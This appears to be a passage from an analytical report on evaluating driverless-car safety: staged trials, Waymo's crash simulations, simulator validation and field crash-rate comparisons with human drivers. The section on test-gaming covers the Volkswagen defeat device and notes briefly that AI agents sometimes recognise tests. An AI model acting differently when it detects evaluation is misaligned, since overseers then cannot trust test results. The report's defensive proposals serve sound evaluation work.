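If a car completes 59 independent trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its probability of failing in the staged situation is below 5%, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. If the car fails once, the developer needs 93 trials to support the same claim.

This works only if the testers draw each trial at random, and independently of the others, from the encounters the claim covers. Repeating one arrangement 59 times bounds the chance of failure only in that arrangement. If a truck hides the officer in 20% of real encounters and the car always fails then, its conditional failure probability is at least 20%, but it could still pass 59 trials with the officer in plain view.

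Partial repetition also weakens the result. A tester who draws ten arrangements at random and runs each six times has 60 passes. If the arrangement completely determines the outcome, these amount to only ten independent results, and the upper bound is 26%.

Tests of automatic emergency braking show how much one fixed detail of a test can matter. This driver-assistance feature has to detect pedestrians, just as a driverless car does. In the standard test of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, the pedestrian dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to Carrier Management (2025). IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) tested other clothes, including reflective ones, and varied the street lighting.

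Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* that a Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed when the dummy wore reflective clothing. The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's night-time test, but that rating was poor evidence that the car would avoid roadworkers, who wear reflective clothing.

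### Replaying fatal crashes from Chandler

Developers can also take their scenarios from real crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) used simulation to estimate what would have happened if Waymo's software had been driving in fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran a driverless taxi service (*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*).

The researchers started with all 107 fatal crashes in the city from 2008 to 2017. They obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had since changed. They then kept only crashes involving cars and other light vehicles without trailers, on roads that Waymo had mapped and that had speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less. This left 72.

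In each crash, the initiator was the person who first did something unexpected, such as running a red light, and the responder was the other party, who had to react. The researchers replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, in the initiator's role in 52 simulations and in the responder's role in 39.

The researchers adjusted the starting position so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. Otherwise, if the original driver had been speeding, software that kept to the limit would reach the junction later and miss the other car by luck. The researchers started the simulation well before the other vehicle came within range of the sensors, then let the software drive normally. The other vehicle took no evasive action. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

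| Role taken by Waymo's software | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect score in the initiator's role is less impressive than it looks, because these crashes began when somebody broke a traffic rule, and a car designed to obey the rules should do well in them. The software avoided the crashes by stopping at red lights, waiting for a gap before turning and staying in its lane. It never had to brake or swerve urgently.

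The responder's role is a harder test. The software avoided 20 of the 32 collisions without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early, and the other 12 by braking or steering hard. In the four crashes it made less severe, another driver turned left across its path at the last moment. The estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7% in one of these, but only from 48% to 37% in another. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

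Waymo's later record on the road shows a similar pattern. By June 2026, Waymo had counted 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected for human drivers. That 48% reduction is much smaller than the 96% at intersections, since careful driving gives less protection against the vehicle behind.

If the 39 responder cases were a random sample of such crashes, a 95% interval for the share that the software can't avoid would run from about 9% to 33%. The real uncertainty is larger because the reconstructions relied on police records, which usually omitted the surrounding traffic, so the simulated car often had a clearer view than a real one would have had. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level, and every road was dry. Scanlon and colleagues also note the software avoided some intersection crashes by only a small margin, so slightly different speeds or positions could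 have changed the result.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

Many of the original drivers in the Chandler crashes may have been drunk, tired or distracted. In its regular collision-avoidance tests, Waymo instead compares the software with its model of an attentive driver.

The model's response time comes from data on human drivers who were watching the road. It is roughly

$$t = a + bT ,$$

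where $T$ is how long the surprising event takes to become clear, so the model reacts faster to a sudden swerve than to a slow drift. Waymo can make the model quicker by lowering $a$, and it uses a quicker version for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. After the response time has passed, the simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. This gives the model an advantage over a real driver, who has to pick one without knowing how it will turn out.

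Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran its software and the model through more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. To pass, the software had to have no more collisions than the model in any group, and no more events with a high risk of serious injury, and it met both conditions.

Comparing results within groups prevents good performance with cars from hiding poor performance with pedestrians, but a weakness in a rare scenario can still be missed if its group contains many easier ones. Waymo concentrates on scenarios that separate quick, attentive drivers from slower ones, because a crash that every driver or no driver would avoid can't distinguish the software from the model. Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur in traffic, so the results don't give a crash rate.

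In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) applied the attentive-driver model to 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes. These are probably the 12 that Waymo's software had avoided with an urgent manoeuvre and the four that it had made less severe. The software again prevented 12 collisions, and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and the model reduced it by 84%.

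The software did at least as well as the model in every case, so the whole difference in collisions comes from two cases. If the software and the model were equally good, the software would do better in both of those cases a quarter of the time. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the software is about as good as an attentive driver in these conflicts than that it is better.

### Crashes that only a machine would cause

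A file of human crashes contains only situations in which human drivers failed, so it will hardly ever include situations that people handle well and the software handles badly. For example, human drivers rarely hit officers directing traffic, so ten years of fatal crashes in one city may not include a single case.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance. A developer's software avoids 90 of them in a replay, but over the same distance it has 95 crashes in situations that people handle easily. Together with the 10 it failed to avoid, that makes 105 crashes, so the software would be more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's record on the road rules out anything this bad for its own cars, but the Chandler simulations alone could not have ruled it out.

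Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their 2021 study and add that driverless cars may face new kinds of conflict because other drivers misjudge what these cars will do or behave differently around them. The 13,000 scenarios have a similar limitation, since they test only how the car responds to other people's surprising actions. They leave out failures of the car's own equipment, such as a broken sensor, which Waymo tests separately.

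To find scenarios missing from its list, Waymo simulates what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over from the software. Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, it reviewed 419 such simulated collisions in which the car was responding to someone else. Its list did not cover 106 of them (25%). In 46 of the 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way.

Waymo built its list of test scenarios from crash databases, near-crashes and years of its own testing, and the list still left out one in four of the collisions that came up. Waymo added scenarios to cover these cases, but the result suggests that developers should expect large gaps in any list they haven't checked against driving on the road.

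### When the developer knows the test

A developer who knows the exact test can improve the car's score without making it much safer. Euro NCAP is adding a crash test at 35 kilometres per hour for a similar reason, according to heise's *Car Safety*. The German motoring club ADAC argues that manufacturers design bodywork and seat belts for higher speeds. As a result, people in the car can face greater forces at 35 kilometres per hour than at 50, as an investigation of the MG3 showed. This can happen without any cheating, because engineers naturally work on the conditions that count towards the rating.

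Public demonstrations give the developer even more control. In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a car driving itself from a house to the company's offices. Its opening caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In testimony that Reuters reported in January 2023, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, said the car had followed a route that engineers mapped in advance, and that drivers had taken control during practice runs. He also said a test car hit a fence while engineers were trying to show that the car could park itself. According to Elluswamy, the video was meant to show what Tesla could build rather than what customers could buy at the time.

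Even an honest film of one successful drive proves little if viewers don't know how many attempts came before it. A car that completes the route 20% of the time has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. If the company films until the car succeeds, the film will look the same whether the car's success rate is 20% or 99%.

Volkswagen went further and programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software did this using the steering, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the emission controls fully only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The cars would have kept passing laboratory tests of the same kind, but researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the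 exhaust on ordinary roads.

A driverless car could behave differently on a test track than on public roads, because the track's map location and empty surroundings are easy to recognise. This could happen without any intent to deceive, if engineers tuned the software mostly on that track. AI agents also sometimes recognise tests.

The best way to keep developers from tuning their software to a test is to publish the type of scenario but keep the exact settings secret. After the developer hands over the final software, an examiner can draw the settings at random, in proportion to how often they occur in reality. The examiner should draw new settings for each test.

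Euro NCAP's 2026 tests vary speed, overlap and position around what used to be fixed points, according to AB Dynamics' *Five lessons from the first six months of Euro NCAP 2026*. AB Dynamics, which sells test equipment, reports that manufacturers now need many more runs to be confident of a result. The extra testing is partly intended, since manufacturers can no longer prepare for just a handful of conditions.

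Outside examiners help most if they don't know which result the developer wants. For the Chandler study, an independent engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo was the client or how it would use the reconstructions. The firm therefore had no reason to make the crashes easier to avoid. But Waymo ran and scored the simulations itself, so only the reconstructions were independent.

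Examiners should also publish every attempt, including abandoned runs and those in which a person took over. Viewers of a demonstration could then see if only one drive in five had succeeded. None of these measures would reliably catch software that recognises the test site, so examiners also need to check that the car behaves the same way on ordinary roads, as the West Virginia researchers did.

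### Checking a simulator against the track

Track tests also show whether a simulator is good enough to rely on. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. It can produce false confidence, when the simulated car passes a test that the real one would fail, which can put a dangerous car on the road. It can also produce false alarms, when the simulated car fails a test that the real one would pass, which waste engineers' time.

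Before each launch of driverless service, Waymo runs about 70 scenarios both on a track and in its simulator, using the same software. It requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it brakes no earlier. Waymo reports that its simulator is conservative in this sense.

Comparing totals is a weak check on individual scenarios. If the real car hit the mannequin in four scenarios and the simulated car hit it in five different ones, the simulator would meet the requirement without reproducing any of the real collisions. The 70 scenarios also use only soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist mannequins, although 52% of Waymo's 13,000 scenarios involve other vehicles.

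In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) ran pedestrian scenarios in a simulator and then on a track in California, using a Lincoln MKZ with the open-source driving software Apollo, and compared the results case by case. The track result matched the simulation in 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation and 93.3% of those that were safe.

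Despite the reassuring second figure, simulation could miss most of the unsafe cases. Suppose these percentages applied to 1,000 random cases, of which 10 were unsafe in simulation. About 73 would be unsafe on the track, including 66 that the simulated car had passed. The study covered few cases and didn't draw them at random, so nobody should apply its percentages directly to another simulator. But the example shows why testers need to repeat some of the simulated passes on the track as well as the failures.

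Part of the disagreement between simulated and real tests comes from the car's own computer. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reported that a model may behave differently after they compress it to run on the vehicle's hardware. They also found reflections and materials hard to simulate. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 measured more than one of four aspects: what the sensors detect, how the software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. A study that measures only how realistic the images look can't show whether the simulated car crashes when the real one does.

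Testers can use paired runs to correct a simulator's estimate as well as to check it. Suppose they run $n$ random cases in both places and another $k$ in simulation only. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the car fails case $i$ on the track, and $s_i$ be 1 if it fails in simulation. The corrected estimate of the failure probability is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\beta s_i) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_j .$$

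With $\beta = 1$, the corrected estimate is the failure rate in the extra simulated cases plus the average difference between track and simulator results in the paired cases. If the car fails 2% of the extra simulated cases, and fails 10 of 200 paired cases on the track but 6 in simulation, the corrected estimate is 2% + (5% − 3%) = 4%.

The best choice of $\beta$ depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two sets of results. If simulated runs are plentiful, the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ of what the track runs alone would give. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 track runs then give the same precision as about 526 without simulation. With a correlation of 0.5, they match 133, and with 0.15 only 102. A simulator whose results correlate weakly with those from the track therefore saves very little track testing, however many runs it can produce. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness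 Determinations* (2020) similarly states that neither simulation alone nor driving alone is enough to judge whether a car is ready.

### Choosing the next physical test

*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same correction to choose which expensive tests to run next. The method starts with a few results from the real system, or from the most realistic version available, and trains a model to predict how badly the system will do in other scenarios. It adjusts these predictions using cheap simulated runs of similar scenarios. It then selects scenarios that are likely to fail but differ from those already tested, runs them, and retrains the model on the results.

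A test on a four-legged robot allowed 30 runs, and the method chose 20 of them. About a fifth of the results were failures of the most severe kind, while the best competing method found none. Across all the experiments, the method found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives. In one driving task, however, results from runs that needed few resources had a correlation of only about 0.15 with results from runs that needed many, in the cases where failures occurred, and the less demanding runs added little. The driving experiments used simulated or recorded data, so they do not show whether the method works on a track.

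Such a method needs a list of candidate scenarios, and past crashes of automated cars are a good source because they can include mistakes that people don't make. Parashar and Fan used a language model to turn crash reports collected by NHTSA into 20 varied scenarios for a simulator. In 17 of the 20, the road type, vehicle movements and presence of roadworks matched the intended category. They then tested a simple driving program on the scenarios. It often hit traffic cones at roadworks but handled larger obstacles better.

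The conversion lost many of the more unusual crashes. Parashar and Fan kept only 235 of the 1,911 reports with a readable description, because they limited the vehicles to going straight or turning, which the simulator could easily reproduce. This excluded crashes involving reversing, for example. Where a report contained no useful detail, the language model made up a plausible crash, which can still reveal a fault but isn't evidence of what has happened on the road.

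Tests chosen to find failures also can't provide the 59-trial bound, because they aren't drawn at random. A developer who can do 100 track runs could use 41 to look for faults and save 59 random ones for the final version. The search should come first, because if a fault were repaired after the 59 random runs, their results would apply only to the version before the repair.

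## Long-term field studies of driverless cars

A field study covers whatever a fleet meets on public roads, including situations that nobody chose for a staged test. Researchers compare the fleet with human drivers by using the number of crashes and miles driven for each. The result depends heavily on what they count as a crash and which miles of human driving they use.

### Counting the same crashes on both sides

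Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. Until an amendment took effect in June 2025, companies had to report almost any physical contact. Even scraping the car's underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and well over half of crashes that only damage property are not reported to the police.

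Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied the company reports for IIHS. After removing duplicates and incidents off public roads, they counted 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024, over about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% more than the 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. But they judged that human drivers would have reported at most 64 of the 372 to the police. Counting only those 64, Waymo's rate is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate.

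The three researchers read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They counted doubtful cases as reportable. These judgments are subjective, but Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if 139 of the 308 rejected crashes (45%) belonged in the count. In the NHTSA file, 16% of the rejected crashes across all companies have a record of police involvement. If the same share of Waymo's rejected crashes were added to its count, its rate would be about 44% below the human rate instead of 68%.

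Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, has argued from early California data that driverless cars had more non-fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo does not name her in its account of its methods, but it responds to unfavourable comparisons in general by saying that reporting rules differ and that researchers can easily confuse crashes with crashed vehicles.

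Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is calculated the second way, because it counts every crash involving one of the fleet's cars but only the fleet's own miles. The human benchmark therefore has to count crashed vehicles too. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Using the first figure as the benchmark would overstate any fleet's crash risk relative to human drivers by a factor of almost 1.8.

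Counting injured people instead would make a growing fleet seem to be getting safer even if each car crashed as often as before. As the fleet grows, more of its crashes involve two of its own cars, so the same number of injuries is spread over more of the fleet's miles.

Researchers can partly avoid the reporting problem by studying more severe outcomes. Waymo concentrates on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. For injury crashes, it also divides the human rate by 0.68 to allow for the 32% that go unreported. The resulting benchmark is 3.77 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo's cars, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so those comparisons probably favour human drivers slightly.

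Whether a car was towed is a less objective measure of severity, because companies tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in the NHTSA file after which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 after which the other vehicle did. Counting tows as a sign of severity therefore overstates how severe the automated cars' crashes are.

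### Matching the roads

Crash rates vary within a city, and a taxi fleet spends most of its time where people want rides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their citywide rate is 2.8. A fleet with a rate of 2.4 appears to be 14% lower. But if 70% of the fleet's miles are downtown, human drivers with the same mix of miles would have a rate of 4.8, so the fleet's rate is 50% lower.

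The general formula for such a benchmark is

$$B = \sum_j w_j\, b_j ,$$

where $b_j$ is the human crash rate in area $j$ and $w_j$ is the share of the fleet's miles driven there. Waymo calculates its benchmark this way, using only passenger vehicles on surface streets. Teoh and colleagues also leave out freeways, but they compare Waymo with all vehicles across each whole urban area. Their method is easier for others to repeat but matches the fleet's driving less closely.

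Neither benchmark is matched for time of day, because the human mileage data don't include it. Of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If this is because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, matching for time of day would raise the benchmark and increase Waymo's advantage.

### How much chance leaves open

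By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries in 271.3 million rider-only miles, compared with the 58 predicted by its benchmark. That is a 95% reduction, but the count is so small that it could easily have been 1 or 6 by chance.

Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals to show how much such a count could vary by chance. If the fleet had $x$ crashes, the interval for the expected number runs from $\mu_L$ to $\mu_U$, where

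$$\sum_{j=x}^{\infty} e^{-\mu_L}\frac{\mu_L^{\,j}}{j!} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{x} e^{-\mu_U}\frac{\mu_U^{\,j}}{j!} = 0.025 .$$

The lower limit is the expected count at which $x$ or more events would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the expected count at which $x$ or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For $x=3$, the limits are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing each by 58 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a reduction of 85% to 99%. Chance variation in the human rate adds very little uncertainty, because that rate comes from billions of miles.

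With so few crashes, classification errors could affect the result as much as chance. Waymo requests police reports only for crashes that it has reported to NHTSA as serious or fatal, so it could miss a crash that it classified as moderate but in which the police recorded an incapacitating injury. If it had missed three such crashes, the reduction would be 90% instead of 95%.

Waymo also marks a crash as "unknown" if the police report doesn't arrive before publication, so the newest counts may be too low. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) published results for 220 million miles that imply about 3 serious crashes, compared with 50 expected. About 50 million miles later, the count was still 3. Some reports may be missing, but a fleet with Waymo's earlier rate would have an even chance of driving that far without another serious crash.

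### Which crashes the cars avoid

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's researchers. It covers 56.7 million rider-only miles up to January 2025 and sorts the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, as were those involving a single vehicle. No type was significantly more common, although a small increase in a type with very few crashes might not be statistically significant.

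The totals to June 2026 are much larger. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes and about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 and 437. Most of the airbags that deployed were in other vehicles. Airbags in Waymo's own cars deployed about 95% less often than in the human benchmark, compared with 82% less often for airbags in any vehicle involved.

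The table shows Waymo's crash rates as a fraction of the human rate, so 1 means no difference. The categories in the two columns are similar but not identical.

| Type of crash | Waymo: injury crashes to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intersection, or side-on and angled | 0.04 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Sideswipe or lane change | 0.18 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
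| Front to rear | 0.52 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
| One vehicle only | 0.03 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 0.07 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 0.14 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 0.18 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The cyclist figures conflict. Teoh and colleagues had only three crashes with cyclists, so their estimate is very uncertain, but even the lower end of their interval is well above Waymo's 0.14. This may be partly because companies must report any crash involving a cyclist. Teoh and colleagues note that the company reports are therefore more likely than police records to include very minor crashes, whereas Waymo's figure covers only crashes that injured someone. The gap at intersections is also too large to be chance. Severity may explain part of it, since a car that brakes late but hard can turn a crash that would have injured someone into one that only damages the vehicles. The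 difference in categories could also explain some of it.

Teoh and colleagues found that, in two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than into human-driven cars, but the uncertainty interval for that estimate narrowly includes no difference.

Jang studied the same question for all companies, using only the ratio of crashes as the rear vehicle to crashes as the front vehicle. Among human drivers the ratio is 1, since every rear-end crash has one of each. For driverless cars it was 0.12, or about one crash as the rear vehicle for every eight as the front one. Without Waymo the ratio was 0.14, with an interval from 0 to 0.45, so other companies' cars probably share the pattern. If driverless cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, that would also lower the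 ratio, and some of the apparent advantage would not be real.

Researchers who rely on the companies' written descriptions may get too favourable a picture. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle hit the other from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang therefore used the points of contact for the ratio. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions themselves, which may have led to fewer errors, but their 91% comes from only two crashes, so a few misread descriptions would change it a great deal.

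The three comparisons are not independent, because their mileage overlaps and they share data sources. Nearly all of the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied are among Kusano and colleagues' 56.7 million, which make up about a fifth of the 271.3 million. All three use crash reports to NHTSA and mileage supplied by Waymo. The IIHS study is mainly a check on how Waymo's researchers select crashes and build the benchmark. It does not verify the mileage, but an 82% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles more than fivefold.

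### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are a measure of harm that doesn't depend on police reports or crash reports to NHTSA. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo to compare claims against Waymo's cars and human drivers for injury to other people and damage to their property. In their first study, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had no bodily injury claims and 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers.

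Waymo reports that a second study, covering about 25 million miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have newer safety equipment. The age of ordinary cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

Liability claims mostly concern crashes for which somebody thinks Waymo should pay. If another driver runs into the back of a stopped Waymo car, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer. This may be why property-damage claims fell by 88% while police-reportable crashes fell by 68%. Claims are a better measure than crash counts of the harm the cars cause, but a worse measure of how often they are involved in crashes.

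### San Francisco and Austin

Estimates of how much Waymo's robotaxis reduce crashes differ most in San Francisco. The IIHS study found a 35% reduction there, compared with 76% in Phoenix, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90%, but that is for injury crashes, while the 35% is for all police-reportable crashes.

| San Francisco, per million miles | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
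|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Police-reportable crashes, 2022–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
| Injury crashes, 2022–2024 (Teoh and colleagues) | 0.31 | 1.27 | 75% |
| Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo) | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Most of the gap between the two studies disappears when both count injury crashes. Waymo counts about twice as many injury crashes per mile for its own cars as Teoh and colleagues do, partly because Teoh and colleagues left out many minor cases, such as crashes in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. But Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is five times as high as theirs.

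The correction for unreported crashes explains some of this difference. Without it, Waymo's benchmark would be about 4.6, still 3.6 times the other benchmark. Geography probably explains much of the rest. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's cars drove mostly in San Francisco itself during those years. Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, and human crash rates are generally higher there. Teoh and colleagues also warn that some of the mileage data may contain errors. Recorded human mileage in the San Francisco area rose by 29% in 2024, which lowered that year's human crash rate.

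Local reporting habits may have made the reduction in all police-reportable crashes look smaller in San Francisco. In the human data, 53% of crashes in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29% in the Phoenix area. One possible reason is that police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes, which would make the human benchmark too low. Arizona's lower damage threshold of $300 would also add to the difference. The size of the reduction is also uncertain because the crash count is small. Waymo's cars had 25 crashes in San Francisco where the benchmark predicted 38, and a Poisson interval for the reduction runs from 4% to 58%.

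The least favourable comparison uses Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 and the regional benchmark of 1.27, with no correction for unreported crashes. Even on this comparison, Waymo's cars have 47% fewer injury crashes.

The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers in Austin, by 3% in the paper and 4% in the IIHS announcement. Waymo's cars had 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, and the benchmark predicted 1.9. The Poisson interval runs from 87% fewer crashes to almost four times as many, and one fewer crash would have made the result a 48% reduction. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, 38 times as many as in the study, with 84% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer airbag crashes than its benchmark.

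### Empty cars

A driverless taxi often travels with nobody inside, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo car. Six of those 31 may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 in which the car had passengers.

If every car had carried passengers and 15 in 33 crashes had still caused possible injuries, there would have been about 29 possible-injury crashes instead of 21. The reduction compared with human drivers would then be about 66% instead of 75%, counting crashes of unknown severity as injury crashes for both driverless cars and human drivers. So empty cars explain some of the reduction, but not most of it.

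Jang attributes about 42% of the gap in crash severity between driverless cars and human drivers to some driverless cars being empty. Among driverless crashes above a certain level of severity, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied cars, the 28% rose to 44%. The calculation covers only crashes that happened, so it leaves out the crashes that driverless cars avoided, which account for most of the reduction in injuries per mile.

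Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence that the cars have fewer violent collisions. But passengers who choose a taxi over their own car don't benefit from the empty trips, so their personal risk may fall by less than 82%.

### Roads, software and companies missing from the record

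None of these studies has a statistically significant result on deaths. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury count and says it has not driven far enough to analyse them separately. In the IIHS data, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles are in a fatal crash per 100 million miles on these roads, counting every vehicle in the crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so even two fatal crashes would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

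The comparisons cover surface streets only. In the areas IIHS studied, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements were on interstates and freeways, where Waymo's cars did not yet drive without a human driver. Waymo has since started driverless freeway trips, but says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. None of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow.

Waymo also pools data from all versions of its software. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so 37% of the record comes from the first half of 2026, and the average is weighted towards recent versions. But a bad version would barely change the average. If a new version doubled the injury crash rate for 10 million miles, it would cause about 7 extra crashes, and the overall reduction would fall from 82.1% to about 81.5%.

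The crash rates are for cars that can request help from remote workers. The field data can't show how often the cars would have crashed without that help, or whether it would still arrive in time if hundreds of cars requested it at once. NHTSA's file also doesn't distinguish between remote workers who advise a car and those who drive it.

Waymo's researchers produced the 2025 study and the later figures, and they worked with Swiss Re on the claims data. The crash reports are public, and NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent. The IIHS study is more reassuring because its authors decided for themselves which crashes to count. But some of them had worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for comparing driverless cars with human drivers, so the two groups share ideas about how to make that comparison.

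Hardly any of this evidence shows how safe other companies' cars are. American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable driverless crashes by Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors, but could not calculate a crash rate. A company with a poor record has less reason to volunteer its mileage, so the published results may well come from the safest fleet. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage by place, with separate figures for driverless and supervised miles.

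### What an average can hide

On the surface streets of these five cities, Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Accounting for missing reports or empty cars, or using a less favourable benchmark, reduces the difference but does not come close to removing it. This is the strongest evidence available to a city deciding whether the service prevents injuries overall.

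The same data provide much less evidence about any one rare scenario. Waymo could have had ten of its 183 injury crashes in a scenario where human drivers would have had only one, and its total would still be 82% lower than theirs. Sorting crashes into 11 types helps only if the scenario makes up a large part of its type. For example, a crash involving a police officer directing traffic would count as a pedestrian crash, a type in which Waymo's overall record is excellent.

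By the $3/n$ rule, even a perfect record can't show an improvement in a scenario where human drivers would have had fewer than three injury crashes. Three crashes are about 0.3% of the 1,024 expected, so at the present mileage researchers can't show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in any scenario that causes less than 0.3% of human injury crashes.

It takes fewer crashes to show that the cars are worse. If human drivers would be expected to have 0.1 crashes in some scenario, an equally safe fleet would have two or more only 0.5% of the time, so two crashes would be strong evidence of a problem. But researchers have to name the scenario in advance. If they search through 1,000 such scenarios afterwards, about five will show two or more crashes by chance.

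To match police records, Waymo does not count crashes in which its own car touched nothing, even if the car may have contributed. For example, if a Waymo car stops in front of an officer and two other drivers collide while swerving around it, neither the injury total nor the pedestrian figure changes.

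## Incident reports and recalls

Crash counts leave out events such as a driverless car passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. School districts, police officers and reporters record these events individually, and NHTSA can open an investigation after a single one. If the investigation leads to a recall, the company has to file a public explanation of the defect, and the repair is usually a software update.

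### What one case proves

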